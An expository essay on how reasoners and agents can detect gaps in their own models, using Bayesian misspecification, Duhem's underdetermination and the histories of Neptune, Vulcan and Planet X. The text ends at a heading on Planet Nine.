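# How agents can recognise blind spots in their own models before observing what they miss

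## Gaps a model cannot describe, and what can reveal them

A model is a representation of part of the world, or of what someone wants, that yields predictions or choices. Weather forecasters use models, as do doctors predicting the course of a disease and software that controls a robot arm. Every model leaves things out, and most omissions are harmless. A blind spot is a harmful omission, something that matters to the model's predictions or choices but that the model cannot represent. It can be an object, a law of nature, a distinction between two things the model treats as the same, or something people value.

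Nobody can list the things they have no concept of, which makes it hard to find one's own blind spots. *How can we know unknown unknowns?* (Smithson, 2019) explains the problem by imagining a person who claims to be ignorant of some particular thing X without knowing it. Either the person holds a belief about X while also calling it false, or they have never thought of X and so cannot name it. But a model's errors can still reveal that something is missing. In 1846, astronomers found Neptune, which nobody had recognised as a planet, by calculating from differences between the predicted and observed orbits of Uranus.

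Smithson's argument rules out only claims that specify what is missing. An agent can still coherently believe, and have evidence, that something is missing without being able to say what. Theorists call this awareness of unawareness.

To illustrate the other terms, suppose a family predicts its monthly electricity use by listing its appliances, multiplying the power of each by its hours of use, and adding the results. The list and this calculation are the family's model. The model's hypothesis space is the full set of possibilities among which the family can distribute belief, here every combination of hours that the fridge, oven and lamps might have run. If the model predicts 300 kilowatt-hours and the meter shows 304, the difference of 4 is a residual. If the meter shows 60 more than predicted month after month, the family has an anomaly, which is a residual too large or too regular to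 attribute to measurement error. The hours the oven actually ran are a latent variable because they affect the reading but nobody records them.

Suppose a previous owner buried a heating cable under the garden path, and it still draws current. Then no combination of hours for the listed appliances is the correct explanation. This is misspecification, which means that no member of the hypothesis space is true, or close enough to true for the purpose. The family is also in a state of unawareness, because it has never thought of such a cable. It could even explain away the anomaly by assuming that the oven ran longer than anyone remembers. A flexible model can hide a blind spot in this way, but the family is left with a false belief about the oven.

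### Not being sure, and not having the idea

Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, distinguishes uncertainty from unawareness with the example of an investor who believes he knows that a firm is profitable. The firm is losing money and hiding it by fraud. The investor is wrong about profitability, but he is aware of it as a question. He has no concept of the sophisticated kind of fraud the firm is committing. If someone described it to him, he would see that none of his checks had ruled it out. His overconfidence about the firm's profitability may come from his unawareness of this kind of fraud.

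Unawareness also differs from assigning something zero probability. A colleague can argue with someone who has considered fraud and ruled it out, but someone who has never thought of fraud has no view to dispute. More data on the questions that person is already asking may not help either. Logging the oven's hours would resolve the family's uncertainty about the oven, but it would reveal the cable only indirectly, by ruling out the oven as an explanation for the cable's effects.

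Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) argue in *Position: Knowing Isn't Understanding* that designers of AI agents often treat the two conditions as one. In their account, current agents handle ignorance as low confidence about variables they already represent. If a relevant variable is absent altogether, low uncertainty shows only that the agent is confident within an incomplete description of the task, not that it is safe to act. They base this on a survey of published designs, not an experiment, so it is better evidence of how people build agents than of how often agents fail for this reason.

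### Confidence in the best of a bad list

It would be convenient if belief simply drained away from a hypothesis space that lacked the truth. Under the standard rule for learning from evidence it does the opposite. Bayes' rule gives each hypothesis *H* a new probability in the light of data *D*:

P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H) / Σ P(H′) × P(D | H′)

In Bayes' rule, the numerator multiplies a hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the data under that hypothesis. The denominator adds up these products for the listed hypotheses only. Dividing by this sum, called renormalisation, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

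*Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), a draft chapter by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, gives a good worked example. A factory has eleven machines that make widgets. Ten have a defect rate of one in six, and the eleventh has a defect rate of one in three. An idealised reasoner, which Jaynes calls a robot, receives a box from an unknown machine and tests widgets from it. Each defective widget doubles the odds that the box came from the eleventh machine, and every widget tested turns out to be defective.

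| Defective widgets in a row | Probability of "one in three" | Chance of such a run if "one in three" is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | – |
| 5 | 76% | 1 in 243 |
| 10 | 99% | 1 in 59,049 |
| 50 | within about one part in 10¹⁴ of certainty | about 1 in 7 × 10²³ |

No sensible person who had just seen fifty bad widgets out of fifty would conclude that a third of the box was bad. The right-hand column shows that "one in three" explains the run terribly and "one in six" explains it even worse, but the division keeps only the ratio between them, which hides how badly both fit.

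Jaynes's remedy is to add a third hypothesis, that the machine has broken down and 99% of its output is bad, with a starting probability of one in a million. After eleven bad widgets in a row, the robot considers this more likely than not. The remedy works because Jaynes had already thought of a broken machine, but it doesn't cover other gaps. If 60% of the box were defective, the same arithmetic would make the robot nearly certain of "one in three" again, because a 99% failure rate fits 40% good widgets even worse than "one in three" does.

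*The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the usual general theorem for a finite list of hypotheses that omits the true one. Under standard conditions, as data accumulate, the probability of the closest hypothesis tends to one and the probability of every other hypothesis tends to zero. The closest hypothesis is the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true process. This divergence is the average amount by which the log probability that the hypothesis gives to the data falls below the log probability that the true process gives. The closest hypothesis need not be useful, and *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) warns that it may not be meaningful, particularly when the data contain outliers.

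Belief also does not always settle on the entry closest to the truth. Suppose a reasoner allows that a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, when it is actually fair. Both hypotheses are equally wrong. But 54 heads in 100 tosses, an ordinary result for a fair coin, gives odds of 65,536 to 1 in favour of 80%, and a later run of tails can reverse those odds. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) found in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* that belief can favour worse entries even when one is clearly the closest. In their experiments, which fit lines and curves to simulated data, the best available formula was on the list and was also the simplest. As data accumulated, belief moved to increasingly complicated formulas that predicted badly. They leave open how often this happens with real data.

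In the rule's defence, *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, notes that a Bayesian reasoner's predictions can never fall far behind those of any hypothesis on its list. On a logarithmic score, the total loss relative to a hypothesis is at most log(1/p), where p is that hypothesis's starting probability. Jaynes's robot therefore predicts almost as well as the hypothesis that one in three widgets is bad, but that hypothesis predicts poorly when every widget is bad. The guarantee covers only predictions. If the truth is not on the list, estimates of latent variables and of what causes what can be badly wrong. An agent that is smaller than the world it lives in cannot put every possible world on its list.

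Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that finding such gaps requires something other than the updating rule. Adding a "none of the above" hypothesis is difficult because it is unclear what probability it would give to any data. A statistician can instead check the model by fitting it, simulating new data from it, and comparing the simulations with the actual data. This comparison does not require a third hypothesis. For example, a box that is one-third defective would yield about 17 bad widgets in 50, but all 50 were bad in the test.

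Gelman and his co-workers modelled how income affects voting in American elections, letting some states lean more Republican than others but assuming that income made the same difference everywhere. When they graphed the survey averages against the fitted curves, the two did not match. They then let the effect of income vary by state and found that the voting gap between rich and poor was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They did this without computing the probability that any model was true.

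A misfit between a model and the data is not very informative by itself, because with enough data a statistician can reject almost any model in social science. The misfit in the voting study mattered because it had a pattern, with the effect tending to be weaker in richer states. Passing a check can also be uninformative, unless the check had a good chance of catching the error in question.

### Detecting, locating and identifying

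A model check of this kind shows only that something is missing. Detecting a gap means having good grounds to believe that the model lacks something. Locating it means finding where the missing thing bears on the model, for example which prediction it disturbs, which variable it works through, or which patch of sky it occupies. Identifying it means learning what the missing thing is. The family detects a gap when the bill stays 60 units too high. They locate it by switching off circuits one at a time until the excess disappears with the garden supply, and then identify the cable by digging.

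People can know that a model is wrong long before they have a replacement. Gelman and Shalizi give the example of physics at the start of the twentieth century. The photoelectric effect, the radiation of hot bodies and several other difficulties had made it clear that Newtonian physics needed to change before anybody had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. Physicists today are in a similar position. General relativity and the standard model of particle physics contradict each other, so at least one is wrong, but there is no agreed replacement.

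### Where the fault can lie

An anomaly can come from four kinds of error, not all of which are blind spots. The data may be wrong because someone misread the meter. The calculation may be wrong because someone added badly. An auxiliary assumption, which is a premise the prediction needs besides the theory under test, may be wrong. The family assumes that its list of appliances is complete, and an astronomer might assume the same about a list of bodies in the solar system. Finally, the law itself may be wrong, in this case the rule that energy equals power multiplied by time.

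In the early twentieth-century text *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the French physicist Pierre Duhem explained why an anomaly alone does not show which assumption is false. Nobody derives a prediction from a single hypothesis. If a law L and auxiliary assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ jointly imply a prediction P, then the failure of P shows only that at least one of L, A₁, …, Aₙ is false.

Duhem's example is an experiment on polarised light that Otto Wiener designed to refute F. E. Neumann's claim about the direction in which such light vibrates. If Neumann was right, a certain arrangement of beams should have produced alternating light and dark bands, and none appeared. But Wiener had also assumed that the kinetic energy of the vibration determines the light's brightness, and that a photographic plate records brightness faithfully. Henri Poincaré showed that a physicist could keep Neumann's claim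 by tying brightness to potential energy instead. Reading the plate also requires some theory, which makes it hard to separate bad data from a bad assumption. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the location of an illness from symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and inspect each wheel.

Eliminating candidates from an incomplete list goes wrong in the same way as Jaynes's robot does. Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air. François Arago's reasoning implied that light must therefore be a wave, since particles would have travelled faster in water. Duhem objected that these were never the only two options. James Clerk Maxwell's description of light as an electrical disturbance was on nobody's list when Arago framed the test.

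Duhem offered no rule for choosing what to revise, only the "good sense" of physicists. If a falling weight does not accelerate quite evenly, they blame air resistance and keep the law. Duhem thought this was right, because giving up the law would mean giving up a great deal that works. Yet for a time physicists also blamed unknown disturbances for the way light spreads at the edge of an obstacle, and optics advanced when they instead gave up the principle that light always travels in straight lines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* is sceptical that good sense helps much, since adding an unseen planet correctly explained the errors in the predicted orbit of Uranus but not those in Mercury's.

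Further tests help more, because the four faults have different consequences elsewhere. A faulty meter will misread a load of known size. An appliance missing from the list will stop drawing current when somebody cuts its circuit. If the law were wrong, the neighbours' bills would be wrong too. Each test has its own assumptions, so Duhem's logic still applies, but fewer faults remain plausible.

### Four kinds of clue

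A model may be missing something when measurements differ from its predictions by more than error allows. Other clues are a gap in an otherwise regular pattern and an account that doesn't balance, such as a till that is short at the end of the day. Frequent new finds are another, since a naturalist who catches an unfamiliar moth every night has reason to expect more. People can also learn from disagreeing with an observer who sees something different and can therefore name what they are missing, though Smithson adds that people tend to choose friends who share their blind spots.

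## Neptune: an unseen planet located from errors in another planet's orbit

In March 1781 the astronomer William Herschel discovered the planet Uranus. He noticed what looked like a star with a visible disc, and when he observed it again, it had moved. Earlier observers had recorded Uranus nearly twenty times since 1690, always as a star. Because Uranus takes 84 years to circle the Sun, their sightings were valuable for extending the record over more of its orbit.

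In 1821 the French astronomer Alexis Bouvard published tables of Uranus's motion that allowed for the pulls of Jupiter and Saturn. He could find an orbit that fitted the old sightings or one that fitted the positions recorded since 1781, but no orbit fitted both. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) reports that the errors then shrank during the 1820s, almost disappeared around 1830, and by the 1840s were larger than ever. They amounted to between 50 and 100 arcseconds, at most about a twentieth of the width of the full Moon, but astronomers could measure far smaller angles.

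By 1840 the prominent German astronomer Friedrich Bessel was sure that something was missing. *That Star Is Not on the Map* (Krajnović, 2021) quotes a letter in which he says that existing theory, applied to the known solar system, could not explain Uranus's orbit. He thought the explanation might be a new planet, but he could not yet be sure of that or say where the missing object was.

### The rival explanations

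Astronomers considered faults in the data, the calculations, the list of things acting on Uranus, and the law of gravity. Bouvard thought the old observations, which went back to 1690, were inaccurate, so he based his tables on the modern ones. But Uranus soon departed from those tables too, and errors in the old observations could not explain that.

Urbain Le Verrier, a Paris specialist in planetary orbits, took up the problem in the summer of 1845. Laskar (2017), in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, reports that about 1,300 pages of his calculations survive, apparently all in his own handwriting. Le Verrier recalculated positions from the old observations and selected 262 modern ones. He found that Bouvard had neglected some effects of Jupiter and Saturn. Including them reduced the error for 1845, but the remaining error was still much larger than the errors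 of observation.

Several explanations added something physical to the picture:

- **A comet had struck Uranus around 1781.** One blow would have moved the planet into a new orbit and left it there. The errors kept changing for decades.
- **Uranus was moving through a resisting medium.** Drag acts the same way all the time, so it could not explain errors that grew, shrank and grew again.
- **Uranus had a massive unseen moon.** The moon would have swung the planet back and forth once per lunar orbit, much too quickly to match errors that took decades to develop.

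That left a change in the law of gravity or an unseen planet. Bessel had tested one change to the law in 1823. He supposed that a body might attract different bodies with different strengths. Saturn would then seem to have one mass when it pulled on the Sun and another when it pulled on Uranus. He calculated these masses as 1/2482 and 1/2428 of the Sun's mass. The figure for Uranus conflicted with the mass needed to explain Saturn's effect on Jupiter, so he dropped the idea. Later he timed pendulums made of materials including gold, marble, water and meteorite and, as Krajnović reports, found that gravity was the same for all of them to within six parts in ten thousand.

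Neither result showed that gravity followed Newton's law at Uranus's distance from the Sun, nor did Le Verrier. He told the French Academy of Sciences in June 1846 that people had previously blamed the law for irregularities they could not explain, and that closer study had always proved them wrong. He would therefore change the law only after every other cause had failed. This is a sensible order in which to look for explanations, but it rests on the law's past record and is not evidence about Uranus. The same approach later misled him about Mercury's orbit.

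### Working back from the errors to a planet

Calculating how a known planet disturbs another is a forward problem. Le Verrier had to solve the inverse problem of finding an unknown planet from the disturbance it caused.

He began by subtracting the effects of the known pulls. He had to do this very accurately, because they were much larger than the effect he was looking for. Rodríguez-Moris and Docobo (2024), in *The Discovery of Neptune Revisited*, simulated the planets on a computer and found that Jupiter and Saturn can each shift Uranus by more than a degree, or 3,600 arcseconds. A three per cent error in a shift of that size would be as large as the whole anomaly.

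Le Verrier then assumed a distance. The Titius-Bode rule, a numerical pattern with no theory behind it, gives planets' distances from the Sun as

a = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

where *a* is in astronomical units (AU), the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and *n* goes up by one for each planet. The rule had worked well for Uranus, at *n* = 6. For the next planet it gives 38.8 AU. Le Verrier started from twice Uranus's distance, which is about 38 AU, and placed the planet in the plane of the Earth's orbit.

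The remaining step was to solve for the new planet's mass and orbit together with Uranus's own orbit. He could not take Uranus's orbit as given, because astronomers had fitted it to observations that already contained the unknown planet's pull. Krajnović gives a modern version of the problem from a 1990 analysis by Lai and colleagues. It has seven unknowns: the new planet's mass, its period, the date when it lined up with Uranus, and four numbers describing how Uranus would move without it. The error in Uranus's longitude, meaning its direction as seen from the Sun, is

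Δφ = −γ sin[2(Ω_U − Ω_N)τ] + β₁(Ω_U − Ω_N)τ + β₂ + β₃ sin(Ω_U τ) + β₄ cos(Ω_U τ)

τ is the time since 1822, when Uranus passed Neptune, and Ω_U and Ω_N are the speeds at which they orbit the Sun. The γ term represents Neptune's pull, and the β terms correct Uranus's own orbit.

In June 1846 Le Verrier announced that the unseen planet's longitude was about 325 degrees, plus or minus 10. By the end of August he had revised his estimate of its distance and calculated a full orbit and a mass. Including the planet in the calculations reduced the errors in Uranus's predicted position to a few arcseconds for both old and new observations.

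### Why the direction was better known than the distance

Uranus moves faster than Neptune and overtakes it on the inside. Neptune was ahead until 1822 and pulled Uranus forward, then fell behind and pulled it back. The date when the pull reversed shows where Neptune was, and changing the mass assumed for Neptune would not change that date.

Distance is harder to determine than direction, because a heavier planet further away can have nearly the same effect as a lighter one close by. Le Verrier explained this in 1848, when critics attacked his orbit for Neptune. He said he had put the planet a little too far away and compensated by making it a little too heavy, but nothing could have compensated for a wrong direction.

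| | Le Verrier | Adams | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-major axis (average size of the orbit) | 36.15 AU | 37.25 AU | 30.07 AU |
| Distance from the Sun in 1846 | 33 AU | 32 AU | 30 AU |
| Eccentricity (0 is a circle) | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.009 |
| Period | 217 years | 227 years | 165 years |
| Mass, in Earth masses | 36 | 50 | 17 |

Batygin, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The Planet Nine Hypothesis*, say that predictions of Neptune were much more accurate for its mass divided by its distance squared than for either quantity alone. Le Verrier's figures support this only for the mass. His ratio was about 1.4 times the true value and his mass was more than twice the true value, but his semi-major axis was only 20 per cent too large.

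The equation shows why even that ratio was hard to determine. Neptune goes round the Sun about half as fast as Uranus. If the speed were exactly half, the γ term would become −γ sin(Ω_U τ), which is the β₃ term with its sign reversed. The observations would then fix only the difference between γ and β₃, and raising both by the same amount would not change the fit. The real speed is within two per cent of half, so this is nearly what happens. Lai and colleagues got 890 arcseconds for γ and 841 for β₃, while Krajnović fitted the same equation and got 550 and 505. These are very different estimates of Neptune's pull, but in both fits γ exceeds β₃ by between 45 and 50 arcseconds. A slightly wrong orbit for Uranus could therefore compensate for an overestimate of Neptune's pull.

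Le Verrier stated that the semi-major axis of Neptune's orbit could lie only between 35.04 and 37.90 AU. The true value is about 5 AU below his lower limit. He had found the planet's direction but badly overestimated how much he knew about its orbit.

### The search in Berlin

On 18 September 1846, Le Verrier wrote to Johann Galle, an assistant at the Berlin Observatory who had once sent him a dissertation. The letter arrived on 23 September, and the director, Johann Encke, let Galle search for the planet that night. A student, Heinrich d'Arrest, asked to join him.

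Le Verrier had told Galle and d'Arrest to look for a disc about three arcseconds wide, but they searched for about an hour and found nothing. The star chart in the dome was incomplete, so the chart-maker might just have left out a star that was missing from it. D'Arrest suggested checking the Berlin Academy's new charts, which Bessel had proposed in 1824 so that astronomers could find planets by looking for stars that did not belong. They found the right chart among Encke's papers. It was complete to about the ninth magnitude, much fainter than the naked eye can see. Galle called out the stars he saw and d'Arrest checked them off, until Galle described an eighth-magnitude star that was not on the chart and that had moved by the next night.

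Neptune's longitude differed from Le Verrier's prediction by 52 arcminutes, just under one degree. Seen from Earth, the predicted and actual positions were 1°03′ apart, about twice the width of the full Moon.

Encke believed that the Berlin observers would not have found the planet without the chart. He may have overstated its importance, since Otto Struve at Pulkovo, near St Petersburg, picked out the planet by its disc alone in early October, although he already knew that Berlin had found it. But the chart certainly made a single unlisted star significant on the first night.

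### Adams, and the search in Cambridge

John Couch Adams, a young Cambridge mathematician, had been working on the same problem. MacTutor's *Mathematical discovery of planets* follows the standard account, in which he had calculated an orbit, a mass and a position by September 1845 and sent them to James Challis, director of the Cambridge Observatory. Some historians doubt the date, and Krajnović summarises their case. The date on a note that Adams supposedly left for the Astronomer Royal, George Airy, is only "October 1845", in different handwriting from the rest, and Adams published nothing on the subject until November 1846. His later predictions also varied by about 20 degrees.

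The agreement between Adams's and Le Verrier's calculations helped persuade Airy that the planet was real. This agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because calculations that share an assumption can also share its error. Both men used the Titius-Bode rule and made the orbit too large.

Challis began searching on 29 July 1846 at Airy's urging. He recorded every star in a wide area, planning to compare the lists from different nights. He recorded Neptune on 4 and 12 August. He compared the 12 August list with an earlier one only to check that the method worked, and he stopped at star 39, before reaching Neptune at number 49. His logbook for another night includes a note that an object seemed to have a disc, but he did not follow it up.

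Krajnović points out that Challis had a chart covering Neptune's position that August and did not use it. Cambridge did lack the neighbouring Berlin chart, which is the usual excuse for his missing the planet. Challis had the observations he needed but had not yet compared them with anything that would make the planet stand out.

### Was it luck?

In 1847 the American astronomer Sears Walker found that observers in Paris had recorded Neptune as a star in 1795. He used the half century of motion since then to calculate a nearly circular orbit with a radius of about 30 AU. Benjamin Peirce, a mathematician at Harvard, concluded that Neptune was not the planet Le Verrier had predicted and called its discovery "a happy accident". In Paris, the physicist Jacques Babinet proposed another planet beyond Neptune to account for the difference between Neptune and Le Verrier's prediction.

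Peirce's objection had substance, because Le Verrier's planet would have made two orbits for every five of Uranus, while the real one makes roughly one for every two, and these arrangements disturb Uranus differently over long periods. But once Peirce had a mass for Neptune, from the motion of its moon Triton, he changed his mind about what caused the errors in Uranus's predicted orbit. He found that Neptune could account for the observations, including the 1690 sighting that neither Le Verrier nor Adams had fitted well.

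Modern calculations support him on this. Rodríguez-Moris and Docobo simulated the solar system from 1781 to the late 1840s with and without Neptune. The difference in Uranus's position between the two simulations matched the discrepancy of about half an arcminute that astronomers had seen by 1832, and its rapid growth afterwards, so the anomaly was a real effect of Neptune. This does not show that Le Verrier was bound to find the planet, since the simulation starts from Neptune's known orbit and he had to infer the orbit from the anomaly. *A geometric method to locate Neptune* (Bhatnagar, Vyasanakere and Murthy, 2021) does make that inference, and gets the orbit and mass directly, without fitting a curve, but it uses modern high-precision data.

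Le Verrier's orbit for Neptune was wrong, but it also came close to the real one during the years when Neptune most affected Uranus. He pointed out in 1848 that Neptune had noticeably disturbed Uranus only from about 1812 to 1842. During that period, his elongated orbit brought the predicted planet in to about 33 AU, near the real one. The match was temporary. By 1900, his orbit would have put the planet more than 25 degrees behind its real position, and a search around the predicted position would have failed.

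Timing was therefore the main piece of luck. Lick Observatory's *project one*, an account of how to rediscover Neptune, notes that Neptune's pull on Uranus peaks only when the two planets line up, about every 171 years. The alignment before the one that led to Neptune's discovery was around 1650, before anyone had recorded Uranus, and the one after was in 1993. According to the magazine Astronomy (2022), the near two-to-one ratio of the planets' orbital periods also contributed some fortunate coincidences. Finding the right chart in the same building was lucky too.

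"Happy accident" is still too strong a label, because Le Verrier's use of the line-up was not luck, even though its date was. The label better fits his estimate of the planet's semi-major axis, because the data allowed a wide range of values and he chose one using a rule that turned out to be false.

### What the inference needed

Batygin and colleagues call Neptune the only planet in the solar system discovered from its effect on other bodies' motion, so the conditions for such a discovery must be demanding. Astronomers had to know the pulls of Jupiter and Saturn to within a few per cent or better, or the residual would have reflected errors in those pulls. The pattern in the residual also had to narrow the possible explanations. If observers had seen Uranus only long before or long after 1822, a small correction to its orbit might have absorbed most of Neptune's effect, and the model would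 have fitted well without revealing that a planet was missing.

This method also worked only because the missing object was of a familiar kind. Le Verrier had never seen Neptune, but he knew what a planet was and could describe any planet with a handful of numbers, so he could add one to his model without a new concept. If the law of gravity had been at fault instead, he could still have fitted an imaginary planet to the errors, and he could not have detected the mistake from the good fit alone.

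The prediction had to be tested by other means, because Le Verrier had inferred the planet from Uranus's motion and that same motion could not show whether the planet existed. Astronomers in Berlin tested it by comparing the stars they saw with a chart made for other purposes. They needed only the direction in which to look, the one quantity Le Verrier had determined well.

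## Vulcan and Planet X: the same inference when nothing was there

In 1859, thirteen years after the discovery of Neptune, Le Verrier reported an anomaly in Mercury's orbit and again inferred that unseen matter was pulling on a planet. The anomaly was real, but the matter did not exist. Astronomers searched for it for about fifty years before giving up. A new theory of gravity eventually explained the anomaly.

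Mercury's orbit is an ellipse, and its perihelion is the point nearest the Sun. If Mercury and the Sun were alone, Mercury would return to the same perihelion on every orbit, according to Newton's law. Because the other planets also pull on Mercury, the ellipse slowly turns, and each perihelion lies slightly further round than the last. Astronomers call this the perihelion advance. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024) gives the observed total as about 5,600 arcseconds a century. About 5,026 of these come from a slow wobble of the Earth's axis, which shifts the direction astronomers measure from. The other planets account for all but about 43 of the remaining 574.

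Le Verrier had worked on Mercury before he turned to Uranus. Laskar reports that his first theory predicted the start of Mercury's transit, or passage across the face of the Sun, in May 1845 to within 18 seconds, while the Berlin tables were 77 seconds out. A transit in 1848 agreed less well. According to Ni's *Empirical Foundations of the Relativistic Gravity* (2005), Le Verrier could not then tell whether such a mismatch came from faulty mathematics or from something unknown in the sky. By 1859 he had improved the mathematics enough to rule out the first explanation. When he compared the new theory with 397 observations from Paris and 14 transits, he found a discrepancy of 38 arcseconds a century. In 1882 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb repeated the work with better data and got 42.95.

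| Source of the advance | Le Verrier, 1859 (arcseconds a century) | Later values in Berche and Medina |
|---|---|---|
| Venus | 280.6 | 277.9 |
| Jupiter | 152.6 | 153.6 |
| Earth | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| Saturn | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Mars | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Uranus and Neptune | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Unexplained | 38 | 42.6 |

A wrong mass for a known planet could have caused the excess. Venus contributes more than half of the planetary total, so a Venus about 14 per cent heavier than Le Verrier assumed would have produced the extra 38 arcseconds. But an error that large was hard to believe, because he had estimated Venus's mass from Mercury's orbit in 1843, and his figure was only 3 per cent above one that an earlier astronomer, Burckhardt, had derived from the changing tilt of the Earth's axis.

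### The search for Vulcan

A planet closer to the Sun than Mercury would also make Mercury's perihelion advance. Le Verrier calculated that the excess required either a planet about the size of Mercury or a belt of smaller bodies. He doubted that astronomers could have overlooked such a large planet, so he favoured the belt.

In December 1859 Le Verrier received a letter from Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor and amateur astronomer, who wrote that on 26 March he had seen a small black dot move across the Sun. Lescarbault had timed it with an old clock and the pendulum he used for taking patients' pulses. Le Verrier visited him unannounced, questioned him and believed him. In January 1860 Le Verrier announced a new planet, Vulcan, which he said circled the Sun every 19 days and 17 hours at 0.14 AU. Emmanuel Liais, a French astronomer working in Brazil, objected that he had been studying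 the Sun through a more powerful telescope at the same moment and had seen no planet.

Even if a sighting of Vulcan had been genuine, the planet would have been too small to explain the anomaly. Le Verrier put its mass at about one seventeenth of Mercury's. Pogossian (2022), in *Vulcan and Anomalous Displacement of Mercury's Perihelion*, simulated the solar system with a planet of that mass and found that it would advance Mercury's perihelion by less than 2 arcseconds a century, even in the most favourable stable orbit. To produce the whole excess, Vulcan would have needed 1.6 times Mercury's mass in that orbit, or about three times Mercury's mass in the orbit Le Verrier gave it. Pogossian concludes that people would have known of such a planet since antiquity. This may be too strong, because a planet at 0.14 AU never appears more than about 8 degrees from the Sun and is usually lost in the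 glare. But it would have been brighter than Mercury and could have been seen during a total eclipse.

Other amateurs soon reported dots of their own. Le Verrier adjusted Vulcan's orbit to fit the new reports and announced dates for transits that did not happen. A dot on the Sun was weak evidence anyway. The Berlin observers could check Neptune against a star chart, but nobody can chart the Sun's face this way because sunspots come and go. In 1611 Christoph Scheiner had mistaken sunspots for bodies passing in front of the Sun.

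During the eclipse of July 1878, two respected observers, James Craig Watson and Lewis Swift, each reported two unknown objects near the Sun. Watson's positions did not match Swift's, and neither set matched any known stars. C. H. F. Peters pointed out that Watson had recorded his positions with pencil and cardboard, and that the margin of error was wide enough to include a bright known star. Astronomers searched again at seven eclipses between 1883 and 1908. William Campbell and Charles Perrine of the Lick Observatory photographed three of these eclipses and then declared the question closed. More recently, a search of images from NASA's two STEREO spacecraft found no body wider than 5.7 kilometres on a near-circular orbit in the region where one could survive.

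### Changing the law instead

These searches are also evidence against a belt of small bodies, which would need a large total mass to produce the excess. A slightly flattened Sun would also turn Mercury's orbit, but Berche and Medina estimate that effect at about a hundredth of an arcsecond a century.

The American astronomer Asaph Hall proposed changing the law of gravity. Newton's force falls off as 1/r², where r is distance. If it fell off as 1/rⁿ, the perihelion of a nearly circular orbit would advance on each lap by

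2π[1/√(3 − n) − 1] ≈ π(n − 2)

This is zero when n is exactly 2. Hall set n at 2.00000016, which gives 0.104 arcseconds a lap. Mercury makes about 415 laps a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds. The agreement is not evidence for the law, because Hall chose n to produce it.

Under Hall's law, every planet's orbit turns by the same angle on each lap, because the formula does not contain the size of the orbit. That would add about 17 arcseconds a century for Venus and 10 for the Earth. Berche and Medina report that the new exponent spoiled the results for the other planets.

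In 1915 Albert Einstein published general relativity, in which gravity is the curvature of space and time. It gives an advance on each lap of

6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)]

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, and a and e are the orbit's semi-major axis and eccentricity. None of these numbers was chosen to fit the anomaly. For Mercury they give 43.0 arcseconds a century, and the measured excess is 42.6 ± 0.9. The effect shrinks with distance from the Sun, to 8.6 arcseconds for Venus and 3.8 for the Earth.

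Although Einstein knew the figure for Mercury in advance and so did not predict it, matching it was a demanding test, because a theory with nothing to adjust can easily give the wrong answer. Early attempts based on special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory, gave only a sixth of the observed excess. Gunnar Nordström's 1912 theory also gave a sixth, but in the wrong direction.

Hall's law explained only the number that Hall had used to set its exponent, whereas general relativity also predicted an effect that nobody had measured. Starlight passing the edge of the Sun should bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice what Einstein had calculated in 1911. British expeditions to the 1919 eclipse found reasonably good agreement, although Ni notes that no such measurement before 1960 was more accurate than 10 to 20 per cent.

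### Planet X and the mass of Neptune

Accounting for Neptune's gravity removed most of the errors in Uranus's predicted position, but small ones seemed to remain. Percival Lowell, who had founded an observatory in Arizona, thought another planet was causing them. He began searching for it in 1906, and in 1915 he predicted a planet of about seven Earth masses at 43 AU from the Sun, which he called Planet X.

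After Lowell died in 1916, his observatory eventually gave the search to Clyde Tombaugh, who photographed the whole zodiac, not only the regions Lowell had suggested, and compared pairs of photographs for anything that had moved. In February 1930 he found Pluto, six degrees from one of Lowell's two suggested positions. The match was less impressive than it sounded, because if the two positions were well apart, an object placed at random along the zodiac would fall that close to one of them about once in fifteen tries.

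Pluto was also six times dimmer than Lowell had predicted and showed no disc. Astronomers continued to identify it as Planet X by supposing that it was very dark and therefore larger than it looked. In 1931 Nicholson and Mayall estimated its mass from its supposed effect on the giant planets and got about one Earth mass. A similar calculation in 1942 gave 0.91 Earth masses. Both calculations were circular, because the astronomers assumed that Pluto caused the residuals and then worked out how heavy it had to be.

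Evidence that did not depend on the residuals gave much lower masses for Pluto. In 1976 astronomers found methane ice on its surface. Ice is bright, so Pluto had to be small, with probably no more than a hundredth of the Earth's mass. In 1978 James Christy discovered Pluto's moon Charon, whose motion showed that Pluto had about one five-hundredth of the Earth's mass, far too little to have disturbed Uranus.

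Some astronomers responded by looking for a tenth planet. In 1992 Myles Standish instead recalculated Neptune's pull on Uranus using a new measurement of Neptune's mass from Voyager 2's 1989 flyby. The new mass was half a per cent below the accepted value, and with it the residuals disappeared. Astronomers had been subtracting slightly too much pull, and they needed neither another planet nor a different law of gravity to explain Uranus's motion.

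Lowell could have suspected an error in Neptune's mass without Voyager's data. He could have calculated how large an error would produce his residuals for Uranus, then asked whether astronomers knew the mass that accurately. He would have found that a tiny error was enough. The same check had already made a heavier Venus an unlikely explanation for Mercury's motion.

### Planet Nine and where telescopes look

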